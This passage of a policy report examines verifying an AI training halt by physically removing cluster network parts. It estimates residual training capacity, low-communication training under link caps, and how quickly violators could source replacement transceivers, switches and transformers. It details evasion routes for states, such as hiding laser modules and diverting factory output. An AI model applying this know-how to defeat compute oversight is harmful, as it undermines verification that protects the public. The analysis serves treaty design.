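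Power supplies are the easiest parts to remove. A worker pushes a tab and pulls the module out of its shelf, without having to deal with coolant. Each module provides 5.5 kilowatts, enough for about three accelerators and their share of the rack's other equipment, so a custodian enforcing a total halt would have to take nearly all the modules.

### Why all nine switch trays have to go

A GB200 rack has 18 switch chips, two in each tray. Each chip has 72 ports, which implies that every accelerator has one link to every chip. Removing one tray therefore reduces each accelerator's NVLink bandwidth by a ninth but doesn't disconnect any of them. If a custodian left only one tray in the rack, that tray could still carry 100 gigabytes per second for each accelerator, twice as much as the scale-out link.

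The rack's software might not run with so many trays missing, but Nvidia is making its racks more tolerant of missing parts. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports Nvidia's claim that a Vera Rubin rack can keep working with switch trays removed or only some installed. This helps operators repair a rack without stopping it, but it makes partial removal less effective, as spare switches do in the scale-out network.

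Vera Rubin's compute trays are also quicker to service. They plug into the rack with no loose cables and only two coolant hoses. StorageReview reports that assembling one compute tray for an earlier system, the GB300, took about 100 minutes, and that the new design cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18, to less than six minutes. Faster servicing leaves fewer chances to damage parts, but it would also let a government rebuild the cluster sooner.

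### How co-packaged optics work

In an ordinary switch, the chip's electrical signal crosses a circuit board to reach the plug-in transceiver at the front, which contains its own laser. Fast electrical signals fade quickly in copper. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss on this path at up to 22 decibels, which leaves less than 1 per cent of the signal's power. The transceiver needs a signal processor that uses a lot of power to compensate for this loss.

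With co-packaged optics, the manufacturer puts an optical engine beside the switch chip. The engine is a tiny assembly of optical and electronic chips that converts signals between electricity and light. The short electrical path reduces signal loss to about 4 decibels, which leaves about 40 per cent of the signal's power. Nvidia estimates that the power needed per port falls from about 30 watts to as little as 9. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates that co-packaged optics saves more than half the energy, partly because it doesn't need the signal processor.

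Fibres run from the engines to connectors on the front of the switch, so a custodian has no transceiver to unplug. In an engineering article, NVIDIA describes two ways of attaching the engines. Quantum-X switches hold them in sockets, in groups of three, so a technician could in principle remove them. In Spectrum-X switches, NVIDIA solders 32 engines onto each package, and removing them would probably ruin the package.

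### Lasers as the removable part

Current designs keep the lasers out of the package. Nvidia puts eight lasers in a separate module that plugs into the switch, and fibres carry the light to the optical engines. Broadcom also uses replaceable laser modules in its Davisson switch. ServeTheHome explains that light sources usually have the highest failure rate, so operators need to be able to change them without replacing the whole switch.

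Each of Nvidia's laser modules supplies eight ports. A Quantum-X switch with 144 ports has 18 modules, and the two Spectrum-X models have 16 and 64. A switch can't send light down any fibre without its lasers, so removing them would disable it as thoroughly as removing the transceivers would disable an older switch.

Laser modules are small and dry, and a technician can replace one without disturbing the rest of the switch. This also makes them easy to hide and quick to reinstall. Operators legitimately need spares, which inspectors would have to count. There is also already a market for the modules, and Cignal AI (2026) bases its forecast for co-packaged optics partly on shipments of a common plug-in laser format. A government that acquired enough compatible modules could get its switches working again without touching the sealed modules.

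Storing the whole switch is safer than storing only the lasers, since the owner would also have to replace the switch chips and optical engines. But removing the switch takes longer, because Nvidia cools these switches with liquid. A custodian could remove the lasers first, as a temporary measure, while crews drain and take out the switches.

Co-packaging changes the switch end of a fibre, but the network card at the other end can still have a socket for a plug-in transceiver, as it does in the GB200 rack.

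### How the inventory changes

For a cluster of 131,072 accelerators, co-packaging would greatly reduce the number of parts to store. Nvidia's largest Spectrum-X switch has 512 ports at 800 gigabits per second. In an idealised two-tier network, 768 of these switches could connect every accelerator at that speed. The eight-plane design described earlier uses 6,144 smaller switches.

If every link were optical and used a plug-in transceiver at each end, the network would have 524,288 transceivers. With co-packaged switches it would have 131,072, all at the network cards, plus 49,152 laser modules in the switches.

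Co-packaging makes separation easier in one respect. Locking up a switch also locks up its optics, so inspectors would have fewer objects to count. But each hidden switch they missed would matter more, because it would give a violator 512 fast ports.

### What has shipped

Co-packaged switches are only beginning to reach data centres. Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics* reports that the cloud company Lambda put Quantum-X switches into production use in June 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced at the end of May that Spectrum-X Photonics was in production, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the early adopters.

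Independent analysts describe a slower start than "full production" suggests. LEDinside's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* reports that the market research firm TrendForce found Nvidia had begun shipping to selected partners and Broadcom's shipments were still limited. TrendForce expected the supply of optical engines and advanced packaging to determine how fast production could grow. Liu (2026), in *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it*, also reported concern in June that inconsistent manufacturing yields could cause further delays.

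Cignal AI (2026) expects modest deployment of co-packaged optics in 2026 and tens of millions of co-packaged ports a year by 2030. It also expects manufacturers to ship more than 10 million 1.6-terabit-per-second plug-in transceivers, the fastest current type, in 2026. An agreement that took effect in the next year or two would therefore apply mostly to clusters with removable transceivers, while one negotiated around 2030 would also have to deal with many clusters without them.

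### What to ask of future designs

Some design changes would make parts easier to remove from new hardware. The suggestions and cost estimates here are inferences, since no manufacturer has published a design for this purpose.

The cheapest change would be to prepare switch trays for storage. Manufacturers could state how many times a technician can safely remove a tray and how long it can be stored, and keep the warranty in force if the custodian follows those limits. They could also add holes for seals to the tray handles and the blank panels that cover empty slots. The metalwork would cost very little compared with a rack worth millions of dollars, though testing the trays and extending the warranty would probably cost more than the metalwork.

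Network cards could also become easier to remove. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin's compute tray has modular bays for them. If technicians can slide the cards out without opening the tray, a custodian could take the cards as well as the transceivers. The owner would then have nothing to plug a substitute transceiver into.

Governments could instead ask manufacturers to keep making switches with plug-in transceivers. On Nvidia's figures, using these switches in the 131,072-accelerator network would take an extra 21 watts at each of 393,216 switch ports, or about 8 megawatts in total. That is roughly 4 per cent of the racks' consumption, at 120 kilowatts per GB200 rack. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $6 million a year, which is small next to the price of such a cluster. But power is scarce at many sites, and operators would lose the better reliability that manufacturers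 claim for co-packaged optics.

A more drastic request would be for manufacturers to build a rack that runs only with all its switch trays in place, so that a custodian could disable its scale-up network by taking one tray instead of nine. Operators could then no longer repair a tray while the rack keeps working, and a single fault could idle 72 accelerators. Manufacturers could also use an electronic lock, which requires no removal, to limit how many accelerators can work together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted links for this.

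Racks that divide into smaller groups would reduce the amount of training possible after separation, but they would also serve large models more slowly. The industry is moving toward larger groups. Lockwood describes a future Nvidia rack in which large switch trays at the rear replace the cable backplane, and guesses that six of them will connect 144 accelerators. Removing those trays would remove both the switches and the wiring, leaving an owner less to improvise with. If manufacturers also adopt co-packaged optics for the scale-up network, as Cignal AI expects, fibre could extend that network across several racks, and the smallest group a custodian could isolate without slowing inference would grow again.

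Nvidia plans to contribute its rack and compute tray designs as an open standard, and more than 50 companies support them. Governments could ask the standards body to include seal points and storage ratings instead of negotiating with each manufacturer. New standards would not change racks already in use, which a custodian would have to take apart as they are.

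## Checking what the accelerators can still train without the removed parts

Removing the network parts leaves every accelerator working, so the designer has to estimate how much training the owner could still do. That depends on what one connected group of accelerators can train alone, and on how well the groups can work together over the remaining links. If the owner could still do too much, a violator can train without retrieving the stored parts.

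### What one rack can train alone

A public training run shows roughly what a single rack can do. In August 2026 Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters on 11 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB200 racks. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run should take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up training. That is about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP per rack. Marin has only ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), so using this much hardware doesn't require a large organisation.

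One rack is far too small to train a frontier model. Figures in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) imply that Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a GB200 rack about 600 years. However, a rack can do useful research in days. Before their main run, Marin's engineers tested their design on a series of smaller models, and found and fixed a problem that might have made the main run unstable. Those tests used about 1 per cent of the computing planned for the main run, which one rack could do in about ten days.

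Removing the parts from a cluster of 131,072 accelerators would leave about 1,820 of these racks, and the owner could run a different experiment on each. The owner could also fine-tune its existing models, which means adjusting them with a little more training. In LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, engineers train only a small fraction of the weights, so one rack should usually be enough. Separation therefore does little to stop a developer from improving its algorithms or adapting the models it already has. To prevent that, the parties would need inspectors to check what the racks are running, or a total halt.

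### How much data training and inference send

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the gap between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The corrections from one training step take up 1.34 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Each node (a group of accelerators that holds a copy of the model) has to send that much and receive the same amount. If a step takes about ten seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes a second, which they round down to 100.

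For inference, they assume that each accelerator processes 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token. A node of 72 accelerators then needs about 1.4 million bytes a second, or roughly 1 million. Training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic, so either estimate could be off by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

The experiment used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, connected by a 100-gigabit link. It represented training by fine-tuning two small language models, the larger with 8 billion parameters. The servers exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during fine-tuning (about 1 gigabyte a second in another comparison), while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second.

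They also tried DiLoCo, a low-communication method, and had the servers exchange results only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, more than 10,000 times the rate for text inference.

Slowing such a run is harder than detecting it. Suppose the link could carry only 1 megabyte a second, the hard limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. The conventional run's 10 terabytes take less than an hour and a half to send at 2 gigabytes a second, but would take about 116 days under the limit. The DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours under the limit. By this rough arithmetic, the limit slows conventional training about 2,000-fold but DiLoCo only about 20-fold.

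The test cluster was very small and lacked the fast internal links of commercial training machines. The monitoring program also ran on the monitored party's own computers, so that party controlled what the program reported. Separation depends less on such software because a switch that has been removed can't carry traffic. But the custodian still needs a trustworthy way to limit the links that remain.

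### Fixed sets and the 100-fold target

Kulp and co-authors proposed in 2024 that accelerators should communicate freely only within a small group, which they called a fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues explain that each accelerator is authorised to connect only to others in its set. Links inside the set are fast, while links to the outside are very slow. Secure hardware checks the connections, and the accelerators stop working if they detect an unauthorised change. This complicates repairs, because accelerators in large clusters often fail and each replacement needs permission to join the set.

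Removing a cluster's switches produces something similar without new chips, except that an owner could enlarge the sets by moving cables.

The outside links also need a limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, derives its limit of 1 megabit a second from the goal of making large training runs take about 100 times as long, so that a 100-day run would last 27 years. The calculation starts from the 131 gigabytes a second needed for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Scher and Thiergart assume that low-communication methods let groups exchange results 100 times less often and make each exchange 100 times smaller, which cuts the requirement 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second. Dividing by another 100 for the intended slowdown gives roughly 1 megabit a second.

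The same reasoning gives a general formula:

slowdown = (data per exchange ÷ link speed) ÷ calculation time between exchanges

If the result is below 1, the software can send the data while the accelerators are calculating, so there is no slowdown. The table applies the formula to the 671-billion-parameter model, with ten-second steps and Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction.

| Link to each group | Conventional training | Low-communication training |
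|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 110-fold slowdown | No slowdown |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 1,100-fold | No slowdown |
| 8 megabits (1 megabyte) per second | About 130,000-fold | About 13-fold |
| 1 megabit per second | About 1.1 million-fold | About 110-fold |

If everyone trained conventionally, an ordinary 10-gigabit link would be slow enough to meet the target. The limit is 10,000 times stricter because of low-communication training.

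An owner could also split the layers of one very deep model among groups of accelerators, with each group passing its intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 groups linked at 1 megabit a second could process only about 1,250 tokens a second, even with 100-fold compression. Meta's model trained at about 2,000 times that speed.

### How far low-communication training has come

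In DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model on different data for a set number of steps. The software then measures how far each copy has moved from the common starting point and takes the average over all M groups:

average change = (1/M) × Σ (starting weights − group's new weights)

It uses this average to update the shared model, and every group continues from the updated version. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that exchanging results less often reduces total traffic but not the size of each burst. Newer versions therefore split the model into fragments (24 in their experiments) and send one at each step while the calculation continues.

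*DiLoCoX* (2025) shows that the approach can pre-train a model with 107 billion parameters over a 1-gigabit network. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes another large run, in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet and earned rewards for the computing they contributed. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most using eight Nvidia B200 accelerators each. In each round, the accelerators calculated for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so they were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a 10-billion-parameter model, reached 82.1 per cent.

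Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A single GB200 rack could do that much computation in six months.

The software compressed each update more than 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes, mainly by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. A participant had to fetch 19 of these updates from the others. At the stated maximum download speed of 500 megabits a second, this would take about ten minutes, so the 70-second figure suggests that participants had faster connections or overlapped some transfers with calculation. Over a 1-megabyte-per-second link, fetching the updates would take more than ten hours per round, a slowdown of about 30-fold. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, the slowdown would be about 250-fold, so only this stricter limit would have met the 100-fold target for this run.

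Low-communication training seems to reduce quality only slightly when there are few groups. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and the two models were trained on different data.

Google's comparison is better controlled. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports average benchmark scores of 64.1 per cent with the low-communication method and 64.4 per cent with conventional training. In simulations with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. These models are small, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that the method performs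 better relative to conventional training as models grow.

Adding groups reduces quality. Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight is like dividing the amount of computing by 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six, although no experiment has come close to that many groups.

Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible but unlikely this decade, because the projects attempting it would struggle to get enough accelerators. The owner of a cluster whose parts are stored separately already has the accelerators, so it needs only adequate links.

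Companies and governments also have lawful reasons to improve these methods. Google wants training runs that continue when hardware fails. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, see the methods as a way to combine European data centres that are individually too small for frontier work. The parties should therefore expect to revise their limits as the methods improve.

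*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests responding by either limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to address low-communication training. A GB200 rack left after separation is well above the treaty's computing limit, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring it.

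### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for separation, because much of the work is inference, and a separated rack can generate attempts at a task as fast as before. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by Prime Intellect, more than 800 nodes helped improve a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that the nodes doing inference used four times as much computing as those doing the training. The method also tolerates delay, since attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date.

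Suppose a run normally takes 100 days, with 80 spent on inference and 20 on updating the model. If separation makes only the updates 100 times slower, the run takes 2,080 days, about 21 times as long. If inference took 99 of the 100 days, the run would take 199 days, about twice as long. The slowdown would be smaller still if one rack could do all the updating.

Racks that generate attempts need new weights from time to time. Sending 671 billion parameters at one byte each would take about 62 days over a 1-megabit-per-second link. But an owner occasionally needs fast transfers to load the models it is allowed to serve. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending these through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check each model first. The verifier could also use the server to detect whether the owner kept loading slightly altered versions of the same model, as reinforcement learning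 requires.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether interconnect limits would prevent it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that such limits might stop working if developers began spending most of their training budget on inference to create data.

### An estimate for a whole cluster

These figures allow a rough estimate for a cluster of 131,072 accelerators in 1,820 racks, assuming each rack works at Marin's rate. Based on Epoch AI's trend, splitting a training run across 1,820 groups is like dividing its compute by 4.3. The estimate covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

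| What remains | Effective training in three months | Share of the full cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Full cluster | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 per cent |
| All racks, linked at 1 gigabit per second | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 per cent |
| All racks, linked at 1 megabit per second | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2 per cent |
| One rack alone | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.05 per cent |

A custodian could remove every switch and still leave almost a quarter of the training capacity if each rack kept a single 1-gigabit link. With 1-megabit links, all the racks together would have the training capacity of about four racks.

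The breakout time is therefore the shorter of two times:

- reassembly time + normal training time
- normal training time × slowdown without the parts

A violator with three months of training left and 1-gigabit links would need 13 months to finish without the stored parts. It could finish in five months if it first spent two months on reassembly. With only two weeks of training left, it could finish in about nine weeks without the parts. Making reassembly slower would not extend those nine weeks to the three and a half months of breakout time needed in the earlier example of an open withdrawal.

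With 1-megabit links, the same two weeks of pretraining would take almost 18 years. Two weeks of reinforcement learning would take about ten months at the 21-fold slowdown, which is still long enough. But if inference made up 99 per cent of the work, the violator would finish in four weeks.

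## Estimating how fast withheld parts could be replaced from the market

A violator can also leave the sealed parts in the depot and get equivalents elsewhere. Seals and guards do nothing to prevent this, so the delay depends on the market:

replacement time = (parts needed − stock it can divert) ÷ output it can divert per month + order and delivery time

If the stock alone is large enough to replace the withheld parts, the only wait before installation is for delivery. Crews have to install the parts either way, so replacements help a violator only if they arrive sooner than the sealed parts would. The formula and the estimates below are inferences from market figures.

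### The transceivers for one cluster

Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million transceivers with speeds of at least 400 gigabits per second in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI. That is about 6.7 million a month. The idealised cluster of 65,536 accelerators needs 393,216 transceivers if every link is optical, which is 5.9 per cent of a month's world output, or less than two days' worth. If copper cables connect the servers to the first switches, it needs 262,144, or 3.9 per cent.

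Google's designs use even fewer transceivers per accelerator. I-Connect007's *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* reports TrendForce's projection that nearly 4 million TPUs will need more than 6 million fast transceivers in 2026. At that ratio, about 1.5 per accelerator, a cluster of the same size would need roughly 98,000, or 1.5 per cent of a month's output.

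No government controls all of the world's output, so the table assumes smaller diversions. Chinese companies make about two-thirds of all transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026), and the table assumes they make the same share of the fast ones. The American example is Applied Optoelectronics, a fairly small company. It can make about 200,000 transceivers a month and plans to reach 650,000 by the end of the year, according to Kwon's *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'* (2026).

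| Output diverted | Transceivers per month | Time to collect 393,216, before delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics, August 2026 | 200,000 | 2 months |
| Applied Optoelectronics, planned for the end of 2026 | 650,000 | 18 days |
| A tenth of Chinese companies' output | 440,000 | 27 days |
| Half of Chinese companies' output | 2.2 million | 5 days |

Replacing the parts for a whole country would take much longer. A million accelerators with six transceivers each would need 6 million transceivers, which would take almost three months to produce even with half of Chinese companies' output. But a violator needs only enough accelerators for its forbidden model, so it is safer to base a treaty on the time needed to replace the parts for one large cluster.

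### Why the present shortage offers little protection

An ordinary buyer in 2026 would wait far longer than these figures suggest. Kwon reports that demand at Applied Optoelectronics exceeds supply by 20 to 40 per cent. One customer ordered more than $200 million of its fastest transceivers for delivery in the fourth quarter, but the company could commit to only $70 to $80 million. Li (2026) reports in *直击光博会* that companies at a trade fair in Shenzhen in September said they had filled some of their order books into 2027.

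A government that breaks an agreement can skip the queue by ordering a factory to hand over finished goods. The shortage might also end within the agreement's first months. AI data centres are the main source of demand, so a halt to large training runs would leave factories with spare capacity. Some would eventually close production lines, but until then replacements would be easier to get than they are now.

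Warehouses probably hold few spare transceivers now. Bu reports in *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈* that managers at Chinese optical companies told Goldman Sachs that customers install every transceiver the companies ship. Those managers have an interest in denying that customers are hoarding, and cloud companies don't publish their stocks of spares.

The transceivers already in use are a much larger source. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 42 million fast transceivers shipped in 2025 alone, and one cluster needs less than 1 per cent of that. A government could take them from data centres that do ordinary work. If a technician can remove, clean and pack one a minute, 100 technicians could collect enough for one cluster in about eight working days. A determined government could probably replace one cluster's transceivers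 within a few weeks, and perhaps within two.

### Switches, switch chips and lasers

Switches look no scarcer by volume, since the same cluster's ports amount to about one day of the world output that Weckel forecast for 2025. However, *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) describes tight supplies and much longer lead times for memory, circuit boards and simple electronic components. A factory can't finish a switch if it lacks even one cheap component.

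American companies, mainly Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell, design the leading switch chips, but public figures for how many they sell are scarce. Switch chips are a better point of control than transceivers because the fastest chips need advanced manufacturing, which is concentrated at TSMC.

Co-packaged switches are scarce only because they are new. Bu reports Goldman Sachs's forecast that shipments will rise from 10,000 in 2026 to 92,000 in 2027 and 131,000 in 2028. The two-tier network for 131,072 accelerators needs 768 of Nvidia's largest co-packaged switches. That is about four weeks of forecast world shipments in 2026, three days in 2027 and two days in 2028, so an estimate of replacement time based on 2026 shipments would soon be far too high.

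Laser supply is one of the main constraints on making more transceivers. TrendForce (2026) estimates that manufacturers can make about 50.7 million lasers of the two main types a month, and that Broadcom, Lumentum and Japan's Sumitomo Electric hold 55 per cent of the market. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) found that Nvidia had reserved so much capacity for one type that lead times extended beyond 2027.

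Buyers have escaped such shortages by changing designs. Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption* describes a shortage of short-range lasers that eased in mid-2024, when Nvidia adopted a different type of transceiver. An agreement should therefore define controlled parts by what they do, such as carrying more than a given amount of data, so that it also covers new designs.

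### Large transformers

Large transformers take the longest to buy. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked for three to four years on their main equipment lines. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one component, a type of insulated bushing. Adding production capacity takes two to three years, and a factory that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 should open in 2028.

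These waits apply to the large high-voltage transformers that connect a site to the grid. Smaller transformers inside a site are easier to find, although most critical electrical equipment still takes more than a year to arrive. A custodian that wants removal to cause a long delay should take the large units, even though moving them requires cranes.

Even so, a government could shorten the wait for transformers in several ways. Large cloud companies order them well before starting construction, so some may be sitting in storage or at unfinished sites. Buyers also pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. A party that kept such places throughout the agreement would have a partial stockpile without owning any extra transformers, so the agreement would have to cover orders as well as equipment.

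On-site generators are another option, though they can take years to set up in peacetime. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect a planned Oracle campus in New Mexico to slip to 2029 because the new gas pipeline needed for its power supply has run into regulatory obstacles. A government in a hurry could waive the permits but would still have to build the pipeline.

### What the United States and China could each replace

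China has a clear advantage in finished transceivers. Innolight, the world's largest maker, had 34 per cent of worldwide revenue from optical components for data centres in the first quarter of 2026. Chinese companies together had about 60 per cent, according to Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026).

That analysis was a response to reports in August that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on new Chinese models. Cignal AI thought that Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, would need years to replace the three main Chinese suppliers. Counterpoint Research judged that Western companies could not take on the volume of the two largest Chinese suppliers within 12 to 24 months.

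We can't infer much from these estimates about how long the United States would need to restore one cluster, because they concern replacing most of the supply for a booming industry, which means building factories and training staff. By the arithmetic above, one small American company could supply a cluster in two months, although some of its production is in Asia. The United States would be slow to restore all its clusters without Chinese suppliers, but it could restore a few.

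China's advantage is also smaller than its companies' market share suggests, because they have moved much of their production for American customers to Southeast Asia. Beijing can easily seize transceivers from a factory in Suzhou, but Thailand's government might stop it from taking those made there. Still, Chinese companies told Goldman Sachs that they expect their home market to exceed 50 million transceivers a year, mostly running at 400 or 800 gigabits per second. Counterpoint Research thinks export controls on accelerators keep Chinese cloud companies to slower transceivers, of 100 to 400 gigabits per second. Even if so, China would have plenty that are fast enough for training.

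The advantage is reversed for the components inside transceivers. Chinese companies buy the signal processors for their fast transceivers from Broadcom and Marvell, and many of their lasers from American and Japanese companies. Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* reports that Marvell is acquiring Lumentum, which would give one American company more of the supply of both components.

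Washington could cut off these components after a breach, but that would take effect too late to stop a single cluster. Bu reports that one Chinese company, Dongshan Precision, has secured 10 million signal processors for 2027. At one per transceiver, a month's deliveries would be enough for two clusters of 65,536 accelerators. Li describes transceivers in which the signal processor does less, which could further reduce China's dependence.

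China has similar leverage over American supply. According to I-Connect007, TrendForce has warned that Beijing could restrict exports of the indium phosphide wafers on which manufacturers build many of these lasers. That would also slow new production without affecting transceivers already in American data centres.

China is again better placed to replace power equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Chinese manufacturers are quietly filling gaps in American supply, and that xAI probably uses Chinese transformers or circuit breakers. If a total halt relied on removing transformers, the United States would probably take longer to recover than China.

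Identical rules could therefore produce unequal delays, which Karas considered one of the main difficulties of de-alerting. Removing several kinds of parts would help, because a cluster could not restart until the last of them was replaced. China might find transceivers quickly but take longer to find the fastest switches, while the reverse might be true for the United States. The delays would still not match exactly, since Huawei and other Chinese companies also make switches, and much training can run on switches of moderate speed.

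### Controls on substitutes and stockpiles

An agreement would need a different control for each way of getting replacements.

| Source of parts | How a violator could use it | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| New production | Divert finished parts from a factory | Output declarations with serial numbers, checked at the factory |
| Resale | Buy through intermediaries or under another brand | Sales records that follow each part to a named site |
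| Spares | Keep more than repairs require | A national cap and regular counts |
| Stock from before the agreement | Leave it out of the declaration | Comparison of past sales with declared parts |
| Parts in ordinary data centres | Move them to the accelerators | Inspection of ports and cables at accelerator sites |
| Older or slower equipment | Use more links, or low-communication training | Limits on all links between groups of accelerators |

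Declarations would have to be very accurate. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the fast transceivers made each month, the missing 1 per cent would still equip one cluster in about six months. Market research is far too imprecise. The companies that Goldman Sachs interviewed estimated world demand in 2027 at between 130 and 200 million transceivers, and the difference would equip almost 180 clusters.

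Inspectors could check the declarations against component purchases. A factory that bought a million signal processors and declared 900,000 transceivers would have to explain the difference. This works best while only a few companies sell the processors. Inspectors would also need to count lasers to catch transceivers that don't use a signal processor.

Sales records would have to track the physical part, because a brand name can hide who made it. Cignal AI points out that Innolight sells outside China under the name TeraHop, and asks how a ban would treat a transceiver that Innolight made and Cisco relabelled. Manufacturers could easily get round a rule based on country of origin by moving the final assembly.

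Caps on spares need to apply to a whole country. Even a 2 per cent allowance would let a country with 20 million fast transceivers in lawful use keep 400,000 spares, enough for one more cluster. Parts bought before the agreement are harder to limit, because a party that expected the talks to succeed could stockpile them while it was still legal. Past sales records would show some of these purchases, if manufacturers kept good records and their governments released them.

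Trade controls cannot prevent low-communication training over slow links, because giving each of 1,820 racks a 1-gigabit link would take fewer than 4,000 transceivers of a kind that many office networks use. Only inspecting the accelerators and their cables can detect such training, so trade controls should support those inspections and never replace them.

### The burden on ordinary trade

Tracking would affect many companies that have nothing to do with AI training, because telecoms operators and ordinary businesses use the same kinds of parts. AI demand has already made these parts harder to get. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that RETN, a network operator, found that typical waits for equipment had grown from about three months to between 12 and 15 months. Paperwork and inspections could make these waits even longer.

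The number of suppliers is growing too. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026) cites the research firm LightCounting's finding that companies building cloud data centres were expanding from two or three suppliers to between five and seven. Products for data centres now last one or two years before a new generation replaces them, according to Bu, so negotiators would often have to update any list of controlled models.

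The parties could reduce the burden by tracking only transceivers of 400 gigabits per second or more. This would exempt most smaller networks, but a violator could build a useful training network from 100-gigabit parts. Tracking those as well would subject far more buyers to the rules for a modest gain, so the higher threshold seems better as long as inspectors have good access to the accelerators.

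The proposed FCC ban gives some idea of the resistance a tracking scheme would meet. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16 per cent in a day, and that Counterpoint warned of higher costs and underused accelerators at Amazon and Microsoft. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the FCC left transceivers out of its final rule in September. A tracking scheme would be milder than a ban, but it would cover the same companies and would also need Chinese cooperation.

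### Why accelerators are easier to control

Production of accelerators would be much easier to halt than production of transceivers. Factories now ship about as many fast transceivers in three months as there are frontier AI chips in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could halt the production of new AI chips if they had to, because so few plants can make them. Transceiver assembly has no comparable bottleneck.

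Existing treaty proposals reflect this difference. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, six of the eight proposals track chip production and two cap it. One extends export controls to some non-AI chips, but none of the comparison's categories covers networking parts in general. If an agreement already had inspectors at TSMC to count accelerators, they could also count advanced switch chips there, which would be much less work than tracking tens of millions of transceivers through warehouses worldwide.

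## Choosing between code locks and physical removal

Accelerators are easier to control than transceivers, so an agreement could put locks on the accelerators and leave every cluster intact. Nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s. The locks guard against thieves, rogue officers and allies, but they do not restrain a government that holds the codes.

### How permissive action links came about

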